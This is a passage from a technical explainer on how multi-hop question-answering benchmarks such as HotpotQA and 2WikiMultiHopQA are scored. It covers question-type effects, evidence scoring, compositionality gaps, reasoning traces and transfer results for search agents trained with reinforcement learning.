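Changing the mix alone lowers the score by about 9 points. GLM-5.1 actually scored 81.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 76.4 on HotpotQA, a gap of 5 points. That gap could come entirely from 2WikiMultiHopQA's larger share of comparison questions, so the two scores alone don't show that its questions are easier.

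The effect is reversed for the 2020 baseline. Weighting its score on each question type by 2WikiMultiHopQA's mix of types gives an overall F1 of 42.2, while HotpotQA's mix gives 53.5. The 2WikiMultiHopQA paper reports that HotpotQA's 2018 model scored 41.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 58.5 on HotpotQA, and takes this as a sign that its questions are harder. Since the two models are closely related, the mix probably accounts for about 11 points of that roughly 18-point gap. A larger share of comparison questions makes a benchmark harder for a model that can't compare dates and easier for one that can.

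Among other simplifications, the calculation uses the mix of question types in the whole 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset, although inference questions make up a larger share of the development set. They made up 54 of the 500 questions in Kumar's sample, or 11%. Using that sample's mix instead would raise the 82.5 by only about a point.

Treating HotpotQA's bridge questions as compositional matters more, because about a quarter of the multi-hop bridge questions are intersections. If GLM-5.1 scored 98.1 on HotpotQA's comparison questions, as it did on 2WikiMultiHopQA's, its overall score of 76.4 implies about 71 on bridge questions, a little above its 67.7 on compositional ones. If it did worse on HotpotQA's comparison questions, which people wrote freely, its bridge score must have been higher than 71. LogicRAG also scored higher on bridge questions (58%) than on compositional ones (50%).

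## Checking the intermediate steps

A system can get the right answer through a shortcut or from memory, so both benchmarks also score the evidence it gives for that answer. HotpotQA scores the supporting facts, and 2WikiMultiHopQA scores the supporting facts and the evidence triples.

### Supporting-fact, evidence and joint scores

Each of these scores compares two sets. If $G$ is the gold set of sentences or triples and $S$ is the set the system gives, then

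$$P = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Exact match requires the two sets to be identical. The joint score multiplies the separate precisions and recalls for each question:

$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{answer}} \cdot P_{\text{sentences}} \cdot P_{\text{triples}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{answer}} \cdot R_{\text{sentences}} \cdot R_{\text{triples}}$$

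Joint F1 then combines these two products in the usual way. HotpotQA has no triples, so its version leaves out the last factor.

One question is about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. One supporting sentence names the 6th Earl as the 7th Earl's father, and another names the 5th Earl as the 6th Earl's father. A system could answer correctly but select one sentence too many. In the same response, its second triple could call the 6th Earl "Lord Burghley", a name he once went by, instead of the full title given in the reference.

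| Part | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.00 |
| Supporting sentences | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| Evidence triples | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Joint | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

A system that stops at the 6th Earl still gets an answer F1 of 0.83. If it gives only the first sentence and the first triple, its joint precision is 5/6 and its joint recall is 5/24, so its joint F1 is 0.33. Joint scoring removes most of the credit for stopping one hop early. But the system that answers correctly scores only 0.40, so a low joint score can come from a wrong answer or just an untidy explanation.

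### Why the right sentences are not enough

A system can pick the right sentences by judging each one separately, so a correct selection doesn't show that it combined them. It never has to indicate that the 6th Earl is the same man in both sentences. A careless selection can also score well. Five of the eight sentences in the two Malfunkshun paragraphs are supporting facts, so a system that found those paragraphs and picked every sentence in them would get an F1 of 0.77.

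The 2020 baseline for 2WikiMultiHopQA shows how far apart the scores can be. These are its F1 scores on the test set, from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*:

| Type | Answer | Supporting sentences | Evidence triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 62.6 | 49.5 | 2.9 |
| Compositional | 59.9 | 57.4 | 17.7 |
| Comparison | 27.9 | 65.0 | 12.4 |
| Bridge-comparison | 20.5 | 89.2 | 19.2 |
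| All | 43.9 | 65.3 | 14.9 |

Across question types, the baseline's answer scores fell as its scores for finding the supporting sentences rose. It produced the complete set of triples for only about 1% of questions, and its joint F1 was 5.4.

The score of 2.9 on inference questions may mean that the model found answers without following the chain, but it doesn't prove this. The baseline predicted the relations from the question's wording, and a question about a grandfather doesn't contain the relation "father". The part of the model that wrote triples could therefore have failed even if the part that answered had followed both steps.

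Graduate students averaged 75.6 F1 on the triples for 100 test questions, compared with 16.7 for the baseline. They scored 92.6 on the supporting sentences. Their triple score was probably lower because people and places in Wikidata often have several names, while the reference triples use only one. A student who wrote "Lord Burghley" where the reference used another of his names would lose credit for a correct step.

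In 2023, Ho and colleagues trained a model on answers, sentences and triples together, and it reached 76.7 F1 on the triples in the development set, slightly above the students' average. This is weak evidence that the model understood the steps better than the students did, because a trained model can learn which names to use.

### Does training on the steps help?

Ho and colleagues tested whether learning to produce the steps also improves the answers. They trained the same model with and without the two extra tasks, on 2WikiMultiHopQA and on the R4C subset of HotpotQA. With the extra tasks, answer F1 rose from 77.9 to 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 66.4 to 69.4 on the HotpotQA subset.

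The extra training also made the model rely somewhat less on where answers usually appear. With an unrelated sentence added to each paragraph, exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by 8.9% of its original value with the extra training and 13.4% without it. On the HotpotQA subset, the drop was larger with the extra training (5.1% against 3.0%), though that development set has only 917 questions.

The researchers then altered the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions by replacing each chain question with one of its parts and reversing the operation in each comparison. The model trained only on answers got 37.1% of the altered questions right, and the model trained on all three tasks got 34.2%.

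The second model often produced a correct triple and then couldn't use it. For example, it might output (Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France) but fail to answer a question asking who Charles's father was. It answered 37.5% of the altered questions correctly when its triples were right and, by the paper's counts, 31% when they were wrong, so correct triples made little difference. This is probably because the model predicted a relation for each pair of names separately, and so learned to label pairs and to answer questions as two largely unconnected skills.

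### Asking for each part separately

Another way to check the steps is to ask a model about them. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions and checked the results by hand. One original question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A model correctly answered 1999, but when asked to name the film, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

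This happened often in all three of the systems they tested:

| Share of questions (%) | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole right, at least one part wrong (exact match) | 60.4 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| The same, accepting near matches | 48.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Both parts right, whole wrong (accepting near matches) | 10.4 | 7.8 | 9.9 |

The first two rows show shares of the questions a system answered correctly. The last row shows a share of the questions on which it got both parts right. The second row is fairer than the first, because exact match counted answers such as "the company Mondelez International" as wrong when the expected answer was "Mondelez International, Inc." Even in the second row, these systems got a part wrong on at least two in five of the questions they answered correctly. The most common pattern was a wrong answer to the first part and a right answer to the second,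 as expected if a system matches words near the answer without identifying the bridge entity.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, a general language model. In English, the model got a part wrong in about 12% of the questions it answered correctly. Much of that improvement could come from an easier and cleaner test, because the model saw only the two gold paragraphs and the researchers had removed questions that the tested models could answer from one of them.

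The opposite failure, answering both sub-questions correctly but the full question incorrectly, was about as common in Gemma as in the three older systems. It accounted for 14% of the questions Gemma got wrong, compared with 14% to 17% for the older systems when near matches were accepted. Meng and colleagues often fixed these failures by giving the model the sub-questions one after another, which raised average F1 on these questions across languages from 7.2 to 39.8. Telling the model to think step by step helped less.

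A model that fails a sub-question may still have used the evidence for it. Meng and colleagues measured how much each paragraph contributed to the final answer by removing pieces of text and recording the change in the model's confidence. When Gemma failed the first sub-question but answered the full question correctly, the first paragraph still supplied at least a third of the total contribution. Adding distractors similar to that paragraph also lowered Gemma's scores on these questions. Gemma seems to have used the paragraph even though it couldn't name the bridge entity when asked.

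### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues gave the opposite failure a name in 2022. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it can answer:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both parts right, whole wrong}}{\text{both parts right}}$$

They tested GPT-3 models without supplying paragraphs and found that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured this gap in later models, using 100 examples from each of four tasks. One task is to give the birth year of a book's author, and another is to name the capital of the country that contains a park. The other two involve translation and arithmetic.

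| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons in writing first | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 31% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap less reliably than written reasoning did. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but the largest, with 405 billion parameters, did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

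Small models still have the problem in late 2026. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered nearly every single-hop question from 20 chains but only 11 or 12 of the combined ones. When they were wrong, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), that a model's later layers often don't use a bridge entity its earlier layers have retrieved.

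The gap can overstate how often a model fails to combine facts, because the model may answer one part of a question correctly once without knowing it reliably. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore asked for each fact in several wordings and counted a question only if the model got every version right. This removed 15% to 44% of the questions that the usual test would have counted.

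The remaining failure rate varied widely between models that knew the facts about equally well. On questions that required ordering two dates, Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 qualifying questions, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25 (12%), and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19 (47%). A model that chose at random would fail about half, so DeepHermes-3 may have been guessing. Because these are comparison questions, the results don't show how the same models would do on two-step chains.

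Yu and colleagues also found that letting models write out their reasoning cut such failures by a factor of three to five. The facts were the same in both conditions, so much of the gap comes from having to answer immediately. A current model that reasons before answering will show a much smaller gap than GPT-4o did.

Even when the prompt supplies the facts, a model can answer every sub-question correctly and still fail the full question. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B invented facts about families, places and numbers, and it answered every sub-question correctly for 36 of 165 questions. They report that it failed 88.9% of those 36 full questions, although their results for the separate groups total 28 failures, or 78%. Both rates are far above the 8% to 10% in Tang and colleagues' test, which used systems trained on HotpotQA and questions with only two steps.

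### Reading the model's reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, people can check it by reading it. In 2025, Yadav and colleagues had six such models answer 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and people annotated the 1,440 responses. The team kept 1,080 of them after discarding questions whose answer was missing from the supplied text.

They counted a hop each time the model took evidence from a new document, then compared the hops with those the question required. Each response went into one of seven classes:

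- the right number of hops, all correct
- the right number, but some wrong
- too few, but all correct as far as they went
- too few, and some wrong
- all the required hops, followed by irrelevant ones
- irrelevant hops before or among the required ones
- a misreading of the question

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models made exactly the right hops in about 80% of responses and answered nearly all questions correctly. On HotpotQA, they more often visited documents they didn't need. On MuSiQue, the larger models had fully correct hops in 45% to 65% of responses, and DeepSeek-R1 answered questions correctly far more often than it made fully correct hops.

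The annotators separately marked a response as overthinking if it included needless details from the gold paragraphs or kept rechecking the same fact:

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.9% | 18.7% | 53.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19.1% | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
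| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.2% | 29.3% | 48.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.5% | 41.3% | 61.7% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of about 60 to 75 questions per benchmark, so most have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The rates on MuSiQue are clearly higher, but most differences between models on the other two benchmarks could be due to chance.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models answered nearly every question correctly while overthinking in 19% to 41% of responses. This contradicts Yadav and colleagues' statement that overthinking almost always led to a wrong answer on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, at least for the second benchmark. It is more plausible that most of the few wrong answers involved overthinking, perhaps because models reason for longer when a question is hard for them.

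Reading a response to a complex MuSiQue question takes about four minutes, so the team also tried GPT-4.1 mini as an annotator. Its labels matched the human labels for 74% to 93% of responses on 2WikiMultiHopQA, depending on the model, but only 65% to 76% on HotpotQA.

### Recovering the links between steps

Counting documents doesn't show whether a model knows which step depends on which. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested this directly in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* by asking models to write their reasoning as a graph like MuSiQue's. Each step in the graph is a sub-question with an answer and its source paragraphs, and arrows mark the dependencies between steps.

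The models received less help in each of three successive tests. In the first, the model received all the steps and their answers and only had to draw the arrows. In the second, it received the sub-questions and had to answer them as well as draw the arrows. In the third, it received only the original question and the paragraphs, and had to produce the whole graph.

To score the third test, a program matches the model's sub-questions to the gold ones by similarity of meaning. It counts a gold link from step $u$ to step $v$ as recovered if the model's graph has a path between the matching steps. If $E$ is the set of gold links and $m(u)$ is the model's step that matches $u$, the score is

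$$\frac{|\{(u,v) \in E : m(u) \rightsquigarrow m(v)\}|}{|E|}$$

Five models took all three tests on 498 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA:

| Model | Links, given steps and answers (F1) | Step answers, given sub-questions (F1) | Links recovered, given only question and paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.361 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.923 | 0.807 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.972 | 0.723 | 0.784 |
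| Qwen3-32B | 0.988 | 0.691 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.641 |

Llama 3.1 70B answered the individual steps best but was poor at linking them, while Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern. Answering the steps and laying out how they fit together are therefore partly separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were tested only on MuSiQue, where they recovered 0.890 and 0.809 of the links from scratch, compared with 0.612 for Llama 3.1 70B.

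Liu and colleagues give results by question type only for Llama 3.1 70B. The model recovered 97.6% of the links in comparison questions, 63.4% in chains (compositional and inference questions combined) and 30.8% in bridge-comparison questions.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yadav and colleagues found bridge-comparison questions the easiest type, and Liu and colleagues found them the hardest. Comparison questions moved the other way:

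| Type | Fully correct hops, six models | Links recovered, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge-comparison | 94–100% | 0.308 |
| Comparison | 50–68% | 0.976 |

Most of this comes from what each study counted. For example, a model might be asked whether the directors of *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* are from the same country. It might write that Carlos Atanes directed the first and is Spanish, that John Paddy Carstairs directed the second and was British, and that the answer is no. This response uses all four documents correctly, so Yadav and colleagues would class its hops as fully correct.

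The gold graph for this question has four steps and four links. For each film, one link runs from the director's name to the director's country, and another from the country to the final answer. A model that writes a single step for each film, such as "What nationality is the director of *FAQ*?", merges two gold steps into one. It would normally recover at most two of the four links, even though its reasoning is sound.

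Chains have the same problem. If a model identifies the director of *Whispers* and then goes straight to the original question of where that person was born, its graph has no separate second step, so under the scoring rule it recovers neither of the two gold links. In the third test, Llama 3.1 70B's most common error on MuSiQue was writing too few steps, which probably also explains some of its low score on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

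Comparison questions have only two lookups, each linked to the final answer, so there is little to merge. The link score also ignores extra steps, because it measures only how many gold links the model recovered. Yadav and colleagues did penalise irrelevant hops, which accounted for many of the imperfect responses to comparison questions.

The score also depends on the model. Qwen3-32B recovered 0.923 of the links overall, and 168 of the 498 questions were bridge-comparisons. Even if it recovered every link in the other 330 questions, it must have averaged at least 0.77 on the bridge-comparisons. The 0.308 therefore reflects Llama 3.1 70B and how it writes graphs, and doesn't show that language models in general can't follow these questions.

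The 94–100% range is also less precise than it looks, because Yadav and colleagues had only about 70 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, spread over four types, and one mistake in 17 questions would give 94%. Their result is good evidence that reasoning models usually find the right four facts, but we can't infer much from it about how they would handle a bridge-comparison question with competing chains in the text.

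### What written steps can show

Written steps can show where an answer went wrong. If a model writes that Carstairs was Spanish, a reader can find the error without knowing how the model works internally. Liu and colleagues had some success in finding such errors automatically by sampling ten answers to each step of MuSiQue questions and measuring how consistent those answers were. When the final answer was wrong, the least consistent step was the first faulty one 70% of the time. Picking one of the two to four steps at random would be right between a quarter and half of the time.

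Written steps can also help a model produce the answer, since it reads what it has already written. Failures dropped when Yu and colleagues allowed written reasoning, which is good evidence of this for models that needed the help. A model that can already answer a question directly may write the steps without relying on them.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found cases where a model probably doesn't go through the intermediate steps. They examined Llama 3 3B as it gave only the birth year of a film's director, using a method that translates the model's internal state at each layer into words. The method clearly showed the intermediate answer on other tasks, but here they found no sign of the director's name, even when the birth year was right. The model may have learned a direct association between films and years. If so, it could still name the correct director when asked to explain its answer,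 even though it hadn't used that step to reach the answer.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the steps a model writes. In Liu and colleagues' first test on MuSiQue, 47% of Qwen3-8B's graphs were disconnected when the prompt included an example with no arrow to the final question. With a different example, the share fell to 1%. The model had been copying the example's layout, so the disconnected graphs could not be used to judge whether it understood the question. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an output that may not match how the model reached its answer.

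A stricter check is to change a written step and let the model continue from there. If the altered reasoning about the two directors gives Atanes's nationality as British, a model that relies on its written steps should answer yes. A model that still answers no has not used the altered step, perhaps because it used the paragraph instead or had already learned the answer.

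## Training on one benchmark and testing on the other

A system that learned from HotpotQA how to combine facts in general should also get better at 2WikiMultiHopQA. Many papers from 2025 and 2026 report such gains and treat them as evidence of generalisation. The strength of that evidence depends on how different the two benchmarks are and on what else the system could have learned.

### What the two benchmarks share

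| Feature | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles | The same, about two years later |
| Context | Ten paragraphs | Ten paragraphs |
| Distractors | Bigram tf-idf search | The same search, then matched by entity type |
| Answers | A short phrase, or yes/no | The same |
| Scores | EM and F1 for answers and supporting facts | The same, plus evidence triples |
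| Wording | Crowd workers | Templates |
| Relations | Very varied | 32 |
| Comparisons of any kind, development set | About 20% | 46% |
| Gold paragraphs | Two | Two, or four for bridge-comparisons |

The two benchmarks' comparison questions are more closely related than the table suggests. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* adapted 2WikiMultiHopQA's comparison templates from HotpotQA's training questions, then based its bridge-comparison templates on those. As a result, 46% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's development questions use patterns that come from HotpotQA. A system trained on HotpotQA has seen the original questions, so 2WikiMultiHopQA is only partly a new test for it.

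HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA find distractors in the same way, which may also create a shortcut that works on both. When the distractors came from a search of all Wikipedia, as they do in these two benchmarks, the paragraphs-only model in *MuSiQue* identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4. When the distractors came from the gold paragraphs of other questions, its F1 was 0. Gold paragraphs therefore seem to differ from searched ones in ways a model can detect without seeing the question. A model could learn those differences on one benchmark and use them on the other.

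### Training in the distractor setting

The most informative experiment would train the same model on each benchmark in turn, test every version on both, and report each question type separately. Let $s_0$ be the untrained model's score on benchmark B, $s_A$ its score on B after training on benchmark A, and $s_B$ its score on B after training on B itself. The share of the possible gain that transfers is then

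$$T = \frac{s_A - s_0}{s_B - s_0}$$

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, measured two of these three quantities. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 5,000 questions from each benchmark, with rewards for correct answers and for citing the right paragraphs, and tested each version on the benchmark it was trained on. The answer F1 scores below are for training with the full set of distractors:

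| Benchmark | With distractors, before | After | Gold paragraphs only, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.7 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 48.7 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| MuSiQue | 25.9 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 54.6 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, training added 19 points with distractors but only 1.5 when the model had just the gold paragraphs, so the model mostly learned to cope with distractors. Better answer formatting should have helped about equally in both conditions, so it can't explain much of the 19-point gain unless the untrained model also formatted its answers worse when it had more to read. Training on easy examples first worked better, but the pattern was similar, with gains of 22 points with distractors and 5 without. If training on 2WikiMultiHopQA itself can raise the score this much with so little improvement at combining facts, training on HotpotQA could do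 so too.

Some of what a model learns from one benchmark is also unlikely to help on another. In *MuSiQue*, a Longformer model scored 72.9 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA after training on 20,000 of its questions and 87.7 after training on all of its roughly 167,000. Much of that gain probably came from familiarity with the question templates, which would help little on HotpotQA's freely written questions.

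### How search agents are trained

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from search agents, which are language models that write their own search queries and decide when they have enough information to answer. They don't receive the ten paragraphs, so they can't use cues in how the distractors were chosen. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. An attempt goes like this:

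1. The model gets a question and instructions to reason, search as often as it needs, and then answer.
2. When it writes a search query, a program pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and adds the top three passages to the text.
3. The model continues, and can search again until it answers or reaches a limit.
4. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.
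5. Training makes the words the model wrote in better-than-expected attempts more likely. It ignores the retrieved passages, because the model didn't write them.

The main version of Search-R1 uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, a method called PPO. A simpler method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

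If one attempt out of five is right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The right attempt gets a weight of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5.

Neither method checks the intermediate steps. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes one attempt at a question about who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The model searched for Pech and got results about a different Martín Ramírez. It identified the mistake, searched again, and concluded that Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party. It then searched for the 2018 Mexican election and correctly answered Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The reward didn't depend on identifying the right party, because any other Mexican party would have led to the same answer.

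The choice of reward also matters. ReSearch uses F1 instead of exact match and gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Under that rule, a model that stopped one hop early and named the 6th Earl of Exeter instead of the 5th would receive 0.83 out of 1.

### Which benchmarks count as new

Researchers divide the same few datasets between training and testing in different ways. Search-R1's training data combines HotpotQA with Natural Questions, a set of real queries from search-engine users. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026), which reuses this mixture, reports that it has 169,615 questions. HotpotQA supplies 53% of them. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mixture for a newer agent, MultiSearch. Other agents, including *R1-Searcher* (2025), *TRACE* (2026), *BOUND* (2026) and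 *LoongReflect* (2026), use different training setups. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares several training methods on one shared pool of questions.

| Work | Trained on | Multi-hop and browsing tests not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle |
| Liu and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle |
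| *TRACE* | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle |
| Chen and colleagues | MuSiQue | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle |
| *BOUND* | HotpotQA, MuSiQue, synthetic questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle, FRAMES, GAIA, BrowseComp-Plus |
| *R1-Searcher* | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue, Bamboogle |
| *LoongReflect* | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue, Bamboogle, FRAMES |
| *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue | Bamboogle |

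Testing an agent that was trained on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA doesn't show whether skill transfers from one to the other. A benchmark labeled "out-of-domain" can also overlap with the training data. Jin and colleagues call MuSiQue out-of-domain for Search-R1, but some MuSiQue questions were built from Natural Questions, which is in Search-R1's training data.

### Six explanations for a gain

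A higher score on a benchmark the agent didn't train on could have any of these causes:

| Explanation | A test that would help to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The agent learned to answer in the expected format | Score answers with a judge, or train with a reward for format alone |
| It learned to search better | Supply the gold paragraphs before and after training |
| It learned a shortcut that works on both benchmarks | Add competing chains of evidence |
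| It used remembered facts | Train a comparison model without search, or test on new facts |
| It improved only on comparisons, which are common in the test | Report scores by question type |
| It got better at combining facts | Rule out the other five |

### From HotpotQA to 2WikiMultiHopQA

For comparison, Jin and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search tool. All the systems below use Qwen2.5 models, and those that search use E5, which ranks passages by their embeddings. The scores are exact match. The trained models started from the base versions, while the untrained ones are instruction-tuned.

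| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained, no search | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| 7B, untrained, one search | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| 7B, trained without search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| 3B, untrained, one search | 25.5 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 3B, trained without search | 20.1 | 26.8 | 5.5 | 22.4 |
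| 3B, Search-R1 | 28.4 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 |

The 7B agent scored 13 points higher than the single-search system on HotpotQA and 15 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the gain was at least as large on the benchmark it hadn't trained on.

Training without search raised the 2WikiMultiHopQA score by only about 2 points over the untrained model, or 4 if training started from the instruction-tuned version. Facts picked up from the training questions therefore explain little of Search-R1's gain. Learning the answer format probably doesn't explain much of it either, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the untrained system might have found the right answer in its search results and then written it in a full sentence, which exact match marks as wrong.

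Better searching is the most likely explanation. Jin and colleagues found that the model searched more often as training went on, and chain questions usually need a second search. Results from MultiSearch also support this explanation. It uses the same training data and retriever as Search-R1, but sends three queries at a time and writes notes on the results. With 3B instruction-tuned models, it scored 42.0 on HotpotQA and 41.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 33.1 and 31.0 for Search-R1 trained with GRPO. MultiSearch also retrieves more passages and uses an F1-based reward, so the improvement may not come from the queries alone.

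*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tests the value of good queries more directly by rewarding individual searches as well as the final answer. When the researchers assigned the search rewards to the wrong queries, F1 was 3.7 to 4.8 points lower on multi-hop questions but only 0.4 to 1.4 points lower on single-hop ones. Learning which query to write seems to matter more for multi-hop questions.

Getting better at searching overlaps with getting better at combining facts. To search for where the director of *Whispers* was born, an agent first has to read the name Douglas Jackson in one passage and put it in its next query. This is real use of a bridge entity, but an agent could also do it by habit, copying the most prominent name from each result into the next search without checking that it fits the question.

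The 3B agent's gain on HotpotQA clearly failed to transfer. On HotpotQA, it scored 8 points higher than the model trained without search, but it scored only 0.5 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA and almost 14 points lower on Bamboogle. Its scores were within 5 points of the single-search system's on all four benchmarks, so it may have learned little more than to search once and answer briefly. The agent trained from the instruction-tuned model did better, scoring 31.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 26.4 on Bamboogle.

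Other choices in training also changed the scores considerably:

- The 7B agent that started from the base model scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA than the instruction-tuned one, but 3 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The better agent on the training benchmark was the worse one on the new benchmark.
- With GRPO instead of PPO, the 7B base agent scored 32.6 on HotpotQA and 29.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. That 8.5-point drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA is as large as many published improvements.

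Liu and colleagues compare later agents with Search-R1 using its lower GRPO scores, so the agents look better than they would against Search-R1's strongest version.

### From MuSiQue to both benchmarks

ReSearch trained only on MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions. Chen and colleagues then tested it on the full development sets of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using E5 and five passages per search. They report exact match and the verdicts of a GPT-4o-mini judge. These are the judge's scores for the instruction-tuned models:

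| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained, one search | 49.6 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 32.0 |
| 7B, ReSearch | 63.6 | 54.2 | 33.4 | 54.4 |
| 32B, untrained, one search | 55.7 | 34.9 | 16.0 | 40.8 |
| 32B, ReSearch | 67.7 | 50.3 | 38.6 | 67.2 |

The 7B agent's score from the judge, which accepts answers in any wording, rose by 14 points on HotpotQA and 25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its exact-match score rose slightly less, by 12 and 22 points. This is good evidence that the agent did more than learn to write shorter answers.

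The mix of question types could still explain much of the 2WikiMultiHopQA result. Suppose the untrained system only guessed on comparisons and bridge-comparisons, getting half right, and the trained agent got 90% of them right. These questions make up 46% of the development set, so that improvement alone would account for 18 of the 25 points. Neither ReSearch nor Search-R1 breaks down its main results by question type, so readers can't tell how close this example is to what happened.

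The mix of question types can't explain everything, because MuSiQue has no comparison questions and the agent improved there by 21 points. The agent was trained on MuSiQue, but it also gained 22 points on Bamboogle, whose two-hop questions it hadn't trained on. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the margin of error is about 9 points, well below the gain.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned to reason with search in a way that is "independent of specific knowledge or multi-hop patterns". The 32B results don't fit that conclusion well. The 32B agent beat the 7B one on the other three benchmarks, including by 13 points on Bamboogle, but scored 4 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA. That drop is too large to be sampling error over 12,576 questions, though another training run might not reproduce it. In MultiSearch, the smaller instruction-tuned agent also did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA,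 with 41.2 exact match for the 3B agent and 35.1 for the 7B one. If 2WikiMultiHopQA mainly measured a general skill at multi-hop search, larger agents shouldn't do worse on it.

MuSiQue may also be more similar to 2WikiMultiHopQA than it looks. Two of MuSiQue's sources are collections of questions about standard database relations, such as where a person died. The same kind of relation appears throughout 2WikiMultiHopQA, so training on MuSiQue could have given the agent practice at the lookups 2WikiMultiHopQA requires.

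### Other directions, and failures

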